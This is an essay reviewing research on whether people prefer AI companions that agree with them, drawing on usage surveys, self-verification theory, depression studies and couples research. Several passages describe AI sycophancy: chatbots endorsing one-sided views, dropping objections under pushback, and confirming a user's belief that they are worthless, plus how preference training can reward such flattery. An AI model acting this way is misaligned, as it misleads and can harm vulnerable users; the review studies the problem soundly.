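# Do people prefer AI companions that agree with them, and what follows for how models are trained

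## What an agreeable AI companion is, and what it means to seek one out

An AI companion is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build and sell systems for this purpose. The term also covers general assistants, which companies sell mainly for work, study and looking things up, when people use them for company and comfort. Both kinds tend to agree with their users, often more than a frank friend would. This raises questions about whether people want agreement from a companion, what kind they want, and what happens to users and later models when developers build systems to supply it.

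Replika, an app launched in 2017, is the standard example of a dedicated companion. The user names a character, designs its appearance and decides whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. The app stores past conversations so that the relationship can continue from day to day. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the obvious example of a general assistant. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 heavy users of each and interviewed 30 people at length. They expected practical use of ChatGPT and emotional use of Replika, and broadly found this, though some people wrote with Replika's help and some confided in ChatGPT. Everyone in the survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so the study doesn't show how common this overlap is among ordinary users.

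Estimates of how many people use AI for personal support depend heavily on what one counts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026 for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that about half used chatbots. One adult in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

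Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of online American adults as "companion users" in May 2026. Most of the difference comes from the definition. The main report on the same survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), lists seven uses that qualify a person, including amusing or entertaining oneself. Two thirds of the companion users had used AI for entertainment in the previous six months, while 32% had discussed their feelings with it and 20% had turned to it when lonely. The last two shares equal about 9% and 5% of online adults, close to Pew's result. For support and companionship in the sense used here, one in ten American adults is a better estimate than one in four.

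The rate is probably higher among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

The Elon survey is still useful for showing where these conversations take place. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT and 27% named Google's Gemini. Only 1% named Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. A study of dedicated companion apps alone would therefore miss most companion users.

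### Four kinds of agreement

The word "agreeable" covers several things a reply can do, and a reply can do some of them without the others. Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that her friend Maya has cancelled dinner with an hour's notice, for the third time in two months. The woman is hurt and wants to block Maya's number. She adds that this always happens to her because she is the sort of person people get tired of.

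| What the reply offers | An example |
|---|---|
| A warm tone | "I'm really glad you told me. Do you want to go through what happened?" |
| Acknowledgement of her feelings | "Three times, and tonight with an hour's notice. Most people would be hurt by that." |
| Endorsement of her view and her plan | "She has shown you how little you matter to her. Block her." |
| Endorsement of her picture of herself | "It does sound as though people tire of you. You've seen it happen often enough." |
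| Warmth together with disagreement | "What a rotten evening, I'm sorry. I wouldn't block her yet, though. Do you know why she cancelled? And one friend's diary can't tell you what people in general think of you." |

A warm tone doesn't commit the system to any view, since it could flatly reject everything the woman has written in the same tone. If it acknowledges her feelings, it accepts that she is hurt and that her hurt is understandable, but leaves open whether Maya has done anything wrong. If it says "Block her," it takes a position on Maya after hearing only the woman's side of one story.

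The reply about people tiring of her is unusual because it agrees with her but is unkind. It endorses her self-view, a lasting belief that a person holds about themselves. Because her self-view is low, agreeing with her conflicts with praising her. A flatterer would have told her that everybody adores her. So a person who likes agreement doesn't necessarily like compliments, and researchers can't distinguish the two preferences with an experiment that offers only compliments.

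Validation means telling a person that their feelings, views or actions are reasonable, which may or may not be warranted. Sycophancy in AI is agreement or affirmation beyond what the facts or the user's own interests warrant. The same sentence can be sound validation in one case and sycophancy in another. If Maya had spent two years borrowing money and mocking her friend in front of others, "Block her" might be good advice. A researcher who has only the transcript often cannot tell which case it is, and this affects nearly every attempt to count sycophantic replies to personal questions.

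*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy differently, as excessive or uncritical alignment with what a user asserts, and sorts it by the type of assertion. Informational sycophancy is agreement with a false statement of fact, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Cognitive sycophancy is agreement with a poor inference or judgement, as when a student who has failed one exam concludes that their whole future is ruined and the chatbot replies that they are probably right. Affective sycophancy amplifies an emotion, as when a chatbot tells a user who is furious at a colleague that they are "absolutely right to be that angry".

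This last example goes beyond emotion, because telling someone that they are right to be *that* angry also judges the colleague. "That sounds infuriating" would have acknowledged the feeling without endorsing the judgement behind it. The difference is only a few words, and a user in distress may well not notice it. A researcher who asks people only whether a reply was "supportive" may miss it too.

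For Du and colleagues, human empathy aims to understand and human sycophancy aims to please. But they also hold that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals. If so, this distinction can't separate good replies from bad ones as it stands, but we can examine how the replies vary. Suppose Maya describes the same three dinners from her side, as a tired woman with a demanding friend, and asks whether she should drop the friendship. If the AI encourages each woman to end it because the other is plainly at fault, its verdict depends almost entirely on who is typing, rather than on what happened.

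A single reply may also misrepresent the conversation it comes from. Du and colleagues point to studies in which language models first raised a counter-argument, then dropped it when the user pushed back. The woman might receive the warm disagreement in the bottom row of the table, answer that nobody knows Maya as she does, and find that the next message withdraws the objection. A system that stores past conversations also has more material it can use to endorse a user's self-views. Du and colleagues imagine a companion that brings up last week's stressful meeting and tells the user that they have always been resilient. They expect such tailored agreement to do more harm than a stock compliment, but they report no experiment of their own and offer this as a proposition for others to test.

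Users seem to distinguish validation from excessive agreement. Of the companion users Rainie and Husser surveyed, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, while 35% said that it seems to agree with them too much. At least a fifth therefore get validation from AI without reporting too much agreement, even if everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one. They could be mistaken about that, since an outsider who knew Maya might judge differently.

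### Four meanings of seeking out

"Seeking out" can also mean several things. The woman might read the advice to block Maya and press the thumbs-up button, rating that answer above others she might have received. She might try three chatbots for a week each and keep the one that took her side. She might open the same app every night for a year. Or she might look back at the end of that year, knowing how things went with Maya, and be glad that the app responded as it did. This last example is a reflective preference, which is what a person would choose after time, information and experience of the results, as opposed to an immediate reaction.

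A high rating for an agreeable AI companion doesn't show that people would choose it over a candid one or want it as a friend. A rating takes only a second, and people can give a high one to an answer they don't believe. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people felt better and rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate. Experiments in which people compare agreeing and challenging systems give better evidence of which they would prefer as a companion, but a choice made in a laboratory is still weak evidence of what they would want over the following month.

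Returning is the easiest of the four to observe, since companies log it, but probably the hardest to interpret. People return to a chatbot for many reasons besides agreement. The users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed liked that it was always available and never lost patience, and a chatbot that often disagreed with them could have both qualities. Many users may also not be comparing chatbots, since 53% of Rainie and Husser's companion users regularly used only one chatbot or personality. Use doesn't imply enthusiasm, either. Gault reports that in the Gallup survey, young people in most countries were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one.

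People who use AI more often may also be more likely to have reservations about it. Among companion users who talked to AI daily, 39% told Rainie and Husser that it seems to agree with them too much, compared with 23% of those who talked to it a few times a year. Daily users have had more chances to notice this, and they may notice it without minding. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that people who return to a system approve of everything it does. People's beliefs about companions don't establish which ones they use either, since someone can sincerely believe that honest companions are best and still keep opening one that soothes them.

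People can also seek more or less agreement without changing systems. Rainie and Husser found that 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat or respond to them. Giving instructions is a deliberate choice, so it is better evidence of what people want than a log of visits. However, the question did not separate users who asked for gentleness from those who asked for bluntness.

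### How approval reaches the model

People's approval matters beyond a single conversation because developers use it to shape their models, through preference-based training. A developer starts with a model that has learned to produce fluent text from an enormous body of writing. The model generates two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. Sometimes another model, which imitates people's judgements, does the marking. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers by predicting how much people would probably like them. The developer then adjusts the original model in small steps so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. If the people comparing answers lean even slightly towards the one that takes the user's side, such answers score higher, and training makes the model produce more of them without anyone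 telling it to flatter.

Du and colleagues trace AI sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy, whereas human sycophancy comes from a person's wish to get ahead. The comparisons used to train a reward model are typically ratings that people give soon after reading an answer. If a developer collects such ratings from users, the woman's thumbs-up for "Block her" can enter the training data that same evening. The developer ordinarily has no way to collect her opinion a year later, when she knows whether she was right about Maya.

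## Self-verification theory: why people may prefer being known to being praised

Models trained on people's approval learn to produce what people approve of, which may not always be praise. The woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling believes that people get tired of her. If a chatbot told her that everybody adores her, she might conclude that it had misunderstood her. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued since the early 1980s that such reactions are common. According to his self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think poorly of themselves.

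### How self-views form and why people protect them

People like approval before they have any self-views. Ashokkumar and Swann, in *The Saboteur Within*, cite experiments in which babies about five months old preferred approving voices and smiling faces. Children then notice how others treat them and draw conclusions about what they are like. A girl whose teachers praise her quick answers may decide she is clever, and a boy whose parents mistreat him may decide he is worth very little. As each child collects more similar evidence, the conclusion becomes a firm self-view.

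People then use their self-views to predict what will happen to them. A man who believes he is bad with money expects trouble when he handles the bills, so he leaves them to his wife. If his bank manager calls him shrewd, he may enjoy the compliment, but it also suggests that he doesn't know himself, and that he may be wrong about many other things he knows less well.

In *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) add a practical reason to prefer being known. People who overrate someone expect too much of them, so a clerk who freezes in front of audiences is better off with a manager who knows it. People who underrate someone may patronise them.

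Neither reason requires the self-view to be flattering. The belief "I am bad with money" is as useful for making predictions and keeping a marriage workable as the belief "I am good with money." So once people firmly hold a negative self-view, they have as much reason to protect it as they would a positive one. The self-view needn't be true either. On this theory, people seek feedback that seems accurate to them, and to someone with a mistaken self-view, feedback that shares the mistake will seem accurate.

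The theory also holds that people actively shape how others see them. Earlier research had concentrated on how observers' expectations change the behaviour of the people they observe. In *Identity Negotiation*, Swann argued that this research overlooked how the people being observed try to get their self-views confirmed. For example, people who think they are dislikable and suspect that someone likes them will work to correct the impression.

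### Where the theory parts from self-enhancement

The rival idea is self-enhancement, the motive to be seen favourably, whatever one's self-view. It is the older idea and has plenty of evidence behind it. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) lists some of the findings: people credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, claim to be better off than average, and report feeling better after praise than after criticism. Swann accepts that the motive exists but disputes the stronger claim, made by the psychologists Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg among others, that it generally overrides competing motives.

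| | Someone offers praise | Someone offers criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Person with a positive self-view** | Both theories: welcome | Both theories: unwelcome |
| **Person with a negative self-view** | Self-enhancement: welcome. Self-verification: unwelcome | Self-enhancement: unwelcome. Self-verification: welcome |

The theories differ only in the bottom row, so a researcher who doesn't measure how participants see themselves can't tell which motive explains their preferences. Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so both theories predict that most people in such a sample will prefer praise.

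Researchers who do measure self-views look for two patterns. Suppose that people rate, from 1 to 11, how much they want to read a flattering report and a critical report about themselves. Confident people give the flattering report 9 and the critical one 3, while people with a low opinion of themselves give them 7 and 5. Across both groups, the flattering report averages 8 and the critical one 4. Statisticians call this overall advantage a main effect of the evaluation, and it counts as evidence of self-enhancement. But the advantage is six points among confident people and only two among the others. Because the size of the advantage depends on self-view, statisticians call this an interaction between self-view and evaluation, and it counts as evidence of self-verification.

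In this invented example, both motives are present, yet everyone prefers praise. "Evidence of self-verification" may therefore mean no more than that people with low self-views like praise less than other people do. To show that people with low self-views prefer criticism, a study has to find that they rate it above praise.

### Choosing who will judge you

Swann and his collaborators mostly tested the theory by asking people to choose an evaluator. A participant learns that two strangers have read some of her questionnaire answers, and that one formed a favourable impression of her and the other an unfavourable one. She then decides which one she would rather meet. Swann (1997) reports that people with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. He counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories.

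The 1989 experiments by Swann and colleagues show how narrow the preference for criticism can be. In one, students answered questions for a computer program that supposedly analysed personalities, then said what they wanted to learn from it. When they could pick any topic, half put their best attribute first and only 5% their worst. When they chose two questions from a list about each attribute, they mostly asked about strengths for their best attribute and weaknesses for their worst. These results come from 20 women who thought themselves clearly good at one thing and clearly bad at another. When the researchers added the rest of the sample, many of whom considered even their worst attribute above average, the tendency to ask about weaknesses disappeared.

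In another of the 1989 experiments, 26 students met briefly in small groups and then read invented ratings, supposedly from the other members. One rater praised the student's best attribute, one criticised the worst and one praised the worst. About 85% preferred the person who praised their best attribute to either of the others. Between the other two, 16 students chose the critic and 10 chose the person who praised their worst attribute, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The worst attribute was also usually sport or art, and a student may be comfortable with someone who knows she can't draw but still not want to hear that she is poor company.

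People chose the evaluator whose praise they could believe far more often than any other. Self-esteem made no difference to that choice, although there was weak evidence that students with low self-esteem were more likely than others to choose the critic over the flatterer.

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) recorded people thinking aloud as they chose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator, to find out the reasons for their choices. Those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable evaluator, though many were first drawn to the favourable one. Ashokkumar and Swann quote a participant who liked the favourable evaluation but was "not sure that it is, ah, correct, maybe". Another said of the unfavourable evaluator's verdict, "I think that's pretty close to the way I am." These remarks fit the theory's account of motives, and they are better evidence of motives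 than the choices alone, provided that people's spoken reasons are their real ones. Kwang and Swann later calculated that self-view and favourability each had a small influence on the choices of the 81 participants in the first of the paper's two studies.

The hesitation on the tapes suggests that people judge feedback in two steps. They can recognise at once that a comment is nice, but to judge whether it fits, they have to call a self-view to mind and compare the two, which takes time and attention. Swann, Hixon and two colleagues tested this in *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990). Participants who had to choose between evaluators in a hurry chose the favourable one, whatever they thought of themselves. Those with negative self-views chose the unfavourable evaluator only when they had time to think. In another experiment, participants had to keep rehearsing a phone number while they chose,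 and again even those with negative self-views chose the favourable evaluator. Hixon and Swann (1993) conclude that people who can't call their self-views to mind respond simply to how positive the feedback is.

The samples were small (one experiment had 51 participants), but the finding is relevant to the quick ratings that developers use in training. A person who glances at two chatbot replies and clicks on one is more like the hurried participants than like those who had time to think.

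### What depressed people asked for

Depression is the hardest test of the theory, because depressed people tend to hold firm and very negative self-views. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, recruited 28 people with major depression, 25 with low self-esteem but no depression, and 20 with high self-esteem. They told each participant that two graduate students were preparing personality profiles from the participant's questionnaire answers, but that there would be time to read only one. Participants chose which profile to read after seeing a short summary of each. Everyone saw the same two summaries, one describing a happy, self-confident person and the other an unhappy person who was uncomfortable around others.

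Most depressed participants (82%) chose the unfavourable profile, as did 64% of those with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem. The difference between the depressed and low self-esteem groups fell just short of statistical significance, but both differed clearly from the high self-esteem group.

Participants tended to choose the summary they thought was more accurate. Depressed participants rated the unfavourable summary as more accurate than the favourable one (7.9 versus 5.7 out of 11). The low self-esteem group rated the two about equally. Within that group, all 11 people who found the unfavourable summary more accurate chose it, and 8 of the 11 who found the favourable one more accurate chose that. This is good evidence that perceived accuracy matters, though slightly weaker because participants rated accuracy after choosing, and some may have been justifying their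 choice.

The depressed participants were still interested in praise. Asked how much they wanted to read each profile, they gave the favourable one 7.9 out of 11 and the unfavourable one 9.9. But they were less eager than the confident group to hear about what they saw as their strengths. When all participants ranked five attributes by how much they wanted feedback on each, 36% of the depressed group put their best attribute first, compared with 58% of the confident group.

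Earlier studies had found a similar pattern among students who scored high on a depression questionnaire. Critics objected that these students might not be clinically depressed, and that clinically depressed people, who are in greater distress, might want praise more. Giesler and colleagues answered this objection by confirming each diagnosis in a structured interview. The earlier work still shows how seeking criticism can hurt people. In one study, people with negative self-views felt sad after unfavourable feedback and then asked for more of it. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a study of students and their roommates, found that depressed students sought both reassurance and criticism more than others did. Those who sought a lot of both were the most likely to have roommates who thought badly of them five weeks later.

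Gregg (2009) criticised this research on conceptual grounds, focusing particularly on depression. One difficulty is that people can believe feedback without wanting it. Someone who suspects that her wrist is broken asks for an X-ray but hopes it will show no fracture. Depressed participants might likewise have picked the unfavourable profile because it seemed more likely to be accurate, without wanting their low opinion of themselves confirmed.

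Two findings count against this explanation. Swann and colleagues point out that people work harder to confirm self-views they are certain of, whereas the woman with the sore wrist wants an X-ray because she is unsure. And in one of the earlier studies described by Giesler and colleagues, mildly depressed people asked more about their weaknesses after favourable feedback than after unfavourable feedback, as if to restore a balance. Still, an experiment in which people choose one of two documents can't easily show whether they chose it because they trusted it or because they wanted to hear what it said. The difference may not matter much at first to a chatbot designer, since users who prefer the unkind reply will choose it for either reason, but it matters a great deal for whether they would be glad, on reflection, to have received it.

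### Adding up the studies

Kwang and Swann gathered the studies that had measured both self-views and responses to feedback, and calculated the average strength of each motive. They expressed each average as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 moderate.

| Type of response | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
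|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, such as how accurate the feedback seems | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings after the feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Seeking feedback or evaluators | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality where rejection is a risk | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality where rejection is unlikely | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

People with negative self-views tend to enjoy praise more than they believe it. Kwang and Swann conclude that self-verification is the stronger motive when people seek feedback, but its lead of 0.03 is too small to support that. Their margin of error appears to treat each of the 1,624 participants as a separate measurement of the gap, although there were only 19 studies and the gap varied widely among them. A rough calculation from their figures that counts studies instead puts the gap at about half its standard error, which is indistinguishable from zero.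 By the same calculation, the lead of self-verification in thoughts is also uncertain, while the lead of self-enhancement in feelings holds up. The evidence suggests that both motives affect what people seek, but nobody has shown which is stronger.

The way researchers asked the question may matter more than the average result. When people had to choose which feedback to see, self-verification was stronger than self-enhancement (0.32 against 0.18). When they rated how much they wanted each kind, self-enhancement was stronger than self-verification (0.41 against 0.27). Only six studies used choices and eight used ratings, and their materials and participants differed, so something other than the format could explain the reversal. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a high rating and a considered choice reflect the same preference.

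Kwang and Swann argue that people set self-verification aside when criticism might mean the end of a relationship, because a partner who leaves can no longer confirm any of their views of themselves. They treated dating as risky. Among married couples, they counted a spouse's judgement as risky if it concerned someone's overall worth or a quality central to the relationship, such as warmth, and as safe if it concerned a specific trait, such as intelligence. The clearest experimental support comes from a 1999 study by Rudich and Vallacher, which Kwang and Swann left out of their averages because it mixed criticism with rejection. Its 50 participants believed that the critical evaluator would probably reject them, and the preference for self-verifying partners reversed completely. The comparison of relationships is weaker evidence because Kwang and Swann sorted existing studies into risky and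 safe ones themselves.

### The case for self-enhancement, and later tests

Defenders of self-enhancement have often relied on a 1993 paper in which Sedikides compared the motives in six experiments, and several prominent reviewers thought it settled the matter in their favour. Kwang and Swann reply that five of the six experiments didn't measure participants' lasting self-views, and that Sedikides himself acknowledged that a proper test of self-verification would have to. The remaining experiment found the two motives about equally strong, at 0.50 and 0.46. This reply seems right, so the paper doesn't prove that self-enhancement dominates, but it is still decent evidence that self-enhancement is strong.

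Praise reliably makes people feel better, including people who think poorly of themselves. This is a better argument for self-enhancement if feelings are the best guide to what somebody really wants, but Kwang and Swann see no reason to rank feelings above choices or beliefs. They add that people may enjoy praise because it usually comes with other good things, such as a job offer or a new friend.

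Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, questioned whether self-reports capture the whole emotional response. They had about 150 students at Berkeley and Harvard give a speech to two interviewers, who responded with scripted encouragement or criticism. Students reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem. But among the criticised students, those with lower self-esteem showed smaller rises in blood pressure and less negative expressions, and did better on a creative task afterwards. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that blood pressure also reflects how people appraise a situation, so it is an uncertain measure of feeling. Still, the study suggests that people's reports of feeling good may not fully describe how they took a compliment.

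Swann co-wrote ten of the 19 feedback-seeking studies in the 2010 review, but eight of the nine by other researchers found some self-verification. The ninth, an experiment by Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg with 148 participants, found neither motive. This is reasonable support, although most of these studies were small and a review can't include results that nobody wrote up.

*Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, including Swann, 2013) reports two experiments comparing Americans with people from India and Taiwan. In the first, conducted online with 108 Americans and 108 Indians, people with negative views of their social skills judged a critical description of themselves more accurate than a favourable one. The effect was weaker in India than in the United States. The second compared 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students, who believed that the evaluations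 were real. Self-verification appeared in both countries, but so did a large general advantage for praise, and this time the Americans with negative self-views embraced the favourable evaluation. This last result is a real instance of the pattern in the invented example above. Both experiments asked only whether people felt that a description fitted or that its writer understood them, not whom they would choose.

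Recent work on depression tests the related claim that depressed people act to preserve a depressed identity. *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms* reports two experiments with an invented symptom. The researchers told some participants that colours fade for depressed people who stare at them, and told others that colours grow stronger. Participants who were more depressed tended to see whichever change they had heard was typical of depression. Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, still describe the idea as controversial. Their two preregistered studies found that people who are more depressed also reconstruct the past in ways that make them seem more depressed. These findings make it more believable that people defend even a painful identity, but neither paper repeats the experiments in which people chose an evaluator, which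 are the closest to choosing a companion.

### Praising everyone and mirroring each user

Self-verification theory distinguishes between two kinds of AI companion that both seem agreeable, those that praise every user and those that repeat each user's self-description back to them. A confident user would have trouble telling them apart because he already describes himself favourably. But if a user thinks that people get tired of her, the praising companion tells her she is wonderful company, while the mirroring one says it does sound as though people tire of her.

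If she responds to an AI as people respond to human evaluators, she may like the praise better as she reads it but trust the mirroring reply more after thinking about it. A quick rating would then favour the praising system, even though she might feel that the mirroring one knew her. People may even be more willing to seek unflattering confirmation from an AI companion than from a new partner, because it won't leave them. However, almost all of this evidence comes from people judging other people, and the program in the 1989 experiment was a sham that held no conversation. Whether users treat a chatbot's verdict the same way needs to be tested separately.

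The theory concerns only what people believe about themselves, so it explains why the woman might want agreement about being tiresome but doesn't by itself explain why she would want agreement about Maya. It also applies to one self-view at a time. She may think she is a poor friend and an excellent cook, and a mirroring system would agree with her on both. The 1989 choices suggest that she would most enjoy hearing about her cooking.

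The worrying case is a user who writes "I am worthless". A system that praises users would contradict this, perhaps so cheerfully that the user dismisses it, while one that mirrors users' views of themselves can confirm it without harsh words, for instance by replying that after so many failures it makes sense to stop expecting anything of oneself. The user might well feel understood. This reply is also sycophancy, but a developer who screened only for excessive compliments would miss it because it contains no flattery.

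It is hard to say how many users would welcome such a reply. Giesler and colleagues' depressed participants chose a broadly unfavourable portrait of themselves, which suggests that some would. But Kwang and Swann count a partner's low opinion of someone's overall worth as a sign of rejection, and people in such relationships responded better to praise. A user might accept "you do put things off" from a companion but recoil from "you are worthless", even while believing both. To find out, an experiment could measure users' self-views and then let them talk to a system that praises them and one that mirrors those views.

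A companion can also acknowledge that a person may have the flaw they describe while drawing attention to what is good about them. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest this approach so that the person feels understood and doesn't have to reject the compliment. They cite a study of couples in which people with low self-esteem wrote about why their partner admired them. These people then felt better about themselves and the relationship, and still did two weeks later. Wording mattered in this line of research. Compliments helped when people took them to be about particular things they had done, but could do harm when they prompted people to compare the praise with their overall view of themselves. For the woman, "You kept making plans with Maya after she had cancelled twice, and that was patient of you" may be easier to believe than "You're a wonderful friend".

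## What research on couples and friends says about partners who confirm or challenge

In most of the experiments on choosing an evaluator, participants judged strangers they would know for a few minutes at most. An AI companion that someone talks to every evening for a year has more in common with a spouse or a close friend. For decades, psychologists have studied what people want from these relationships, mostly in couples rather than friends. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it can show which relationships are happier but not why.

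### Accuracy and generosity

In *Authenticity and Positivity Strivings in Marriage and Courtship* (1994), Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon studied 176 married and dating couples. Partners rated themselves and each other on qualities such as intelligence, and rated their relationship. Dating people felt closest to partners who saw them favourably, while married people felt closest to partners who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was unfavourable. Like Kwang and Swann, Ashokkumar and Swann attribute the difference to the risk of losing the partner, which worries people less once they feel sure that the partner is "hooked".

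This explanation is plausible, but the study compared two groups and didn't follow anyone from dating into marriage. Married people are usually older, have been together longer and share a household, and any of these could change what they want. Closeness might also cause the agreement, since a husband who confides in his wife tells her what he thinks of himself. But that wouldn't easily explain why people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who admired them. Ashokkumar and Swann also cite later research in which people whose partners didn't share their negative self-views were especially likely to divorce.

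Two years later, Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They recruited 98 dating couples and 82 couples who were married, engaged or living together. Participants rated themselves and their partners on 21 attributes, such as patient, witty and moody. Murray and colleagues then compared each person's ratings of their partner with the partner's self-ratings, and treated a more favourable view as idealisation.

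People were more satisfied when their partners idealised them. When a partner's view was one standard deviation more favourable, with the other ratings held constant, satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations higher in the married group and 0.24 higher in the dating group. People were also more satisfied when they idealised their partners (0.34 and 0.53), but the same person supplied both of those ratings, which tends to inflate a correlation.

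Murray and colleagues also tested self-verification by checking whether people were happier when their partner's view of them matched their view of themselves. Married people were happier with partners who saw the best in them, whether or not they saw it in themselves. Dating women seemed happier when the views matched, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed one woman whose satisfaction was six standard deviations below the average.

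The findings may conflict partly because the teams asked about different things. Many of the attributes in the 1996 study concerned warmth and temperament, and Kwang and Swann consider a spouse's low opinion of such qualities a risk to the relationship. The 1996 study also included few people who thought badly of themselves. Married participants rated themselves about 6.2 out of 9 on average, and even someone one standard deviation below that was above the midpoint. We can therefore learn little from the study about a user who believes she is worthless. The researchers also measured everything at one time, so idealisation may result from happy relationships as well as contribute to them.

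A partner can also be both accurate and generous. Suppose the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling gives herself a score out of ten on each of four qualities, and two other friends, Ruth and Dan, score her too.

| Quality | Her own rating | Ruth's rating | Dan's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Funny | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Patient | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Easy company | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Ruth and Dan both rate the woman one point higher, on average, than she rates herself, which psychologists call positive bias. But Ruth agrees with her about what she is best and worst at, while Dan has it almost backwards. Psychologists call this kind of agreement tracking accuracy and measure it by correlating each person's ratings with hers. Ruth's correlation is 1 and Dan's is about −0.99, so the woman might enjoy Dan's opinion but not recognize herself in it.

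Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships*, varied accuracy and positive bias separately in an experiment with 55 couples. Partners sat in different rooms and rated themselves and each other on ten qualities related to warmth and intimacy. Each then spent three minutes studying a graph that compared their self-ratings with ratings they believed were their partner's, but which the researchers had invented. The invented ratings correlated with the person's self-ratings at 0.90 on average in the accurate versions and 0.37 in the inaccurate ones. In the positively biased versions, they were 1.66 points higher than the self-ratings on average, and in the others they were almost level.

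The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized.

| Outcome | Effect of accuracy | Effect of positive bias |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings and intimacy | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Feeling understood | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Expecting the relationship to last | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Accuracy and generosity each made people feel better about the relationship. People whose partners seemed to show both gave the highest ratings, though their lead over people who saw only one fell just short of statistical significance. Because the researchers assigned the graphs at random, these results are much better evidence of cause than the surveys.

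The experiment covered only a few minutes in the lives of young couples, 48 of whom were dating. Two of the three questions about feeling understood asked how accurate the partner's perceptions were and how far the participant agreed with them, which comes close to testing whether participants had read the graph. Lackenbauer and colleagues also adjusted their results for self-esteem but did not report whether people with low self-esteem reacted differently, the comparison most important for testing self-verification theory. Still, the experiment suggests that a companion could give the woman a kinder account of herself without losing her trust if it got her particular strengths and weaknesses right.

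### Understanding without agreement

Researchers who study close relationships use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for people's sense that another person understands, values and cares for them. The concept owes most to the psychologist Harry Reis. *Mind the Gap* describes it as the belief that a partner notices and reacts supportively to the most important parts of oneself. Researchers measure it by asking people how true they find statements such as "My partner understands me" and "My partner sees the 'real' me", both quoted in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch*.

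This sense is closely related to how happy people are together. In *A Blueprint for Connection*, a study of couples who used a relationship app, changes in perceived responsiveness went with changes in relationship quality for both men and women. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* reports seven studies, some of which included friends and relatives as well as romantic partners. In all three kinds of relationship, people's satisfaction depended more on feeling known than on feeling that they knew the other person. Two experiments among these studies showed the same pattern, but they measured how satisfied people expected to be.

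Feeling understood doesn't require agreement. A friend might tell the woman, "She's let you down three times, and I think what scares you is that it might be about you." That would show that the friend understands what is troubling her, while leaving open whether Maya has behaved badly. Another friend might take her side by saying, "She's awful, block her," and miss the fear.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Reis and colleagues' definition of responsiveness, as summarised in *What Does It Mean to Be Responsive to a Partner's Sexual Needs?*, includes validating a person's abilities and opinions. If the woman thinks Maya is selfish, she may not feel validated until somebody agrees. A partner could therefore score highly for responsiveness either by being perceptive or by always taking her side. The graph experiment can't separate the two either, because the accurate graphs agreed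 with what participants already thought of themselves. To do so, researchers would need replies that show a full understanding of someone's account but reject the conclusion.

### The person someone wants to become

A partner can also respond to what someone hopes to be. Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, called this the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's idea that the artist only releases a figure already hidden in the stone. The figure represents the ideal self, which is made up of the skills, traits and achievements a person would like to have. A partner affirms the ideal self by seeing the person as able to live up to it and by acting in ways that bring it out. The person then behaves more like their ideal, and over time some of that behaviour becomes a lasting part of them.

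*The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways to help a partner become more like the person they want to be. A man whose wife would like to be more sociable might respond warmly when she is, arrange evenings where she finds it easy, or set an example. He can also hold her back by showing no interest in the goal, disapproving of it, or encouraging in her the qualities he would like to have himself.

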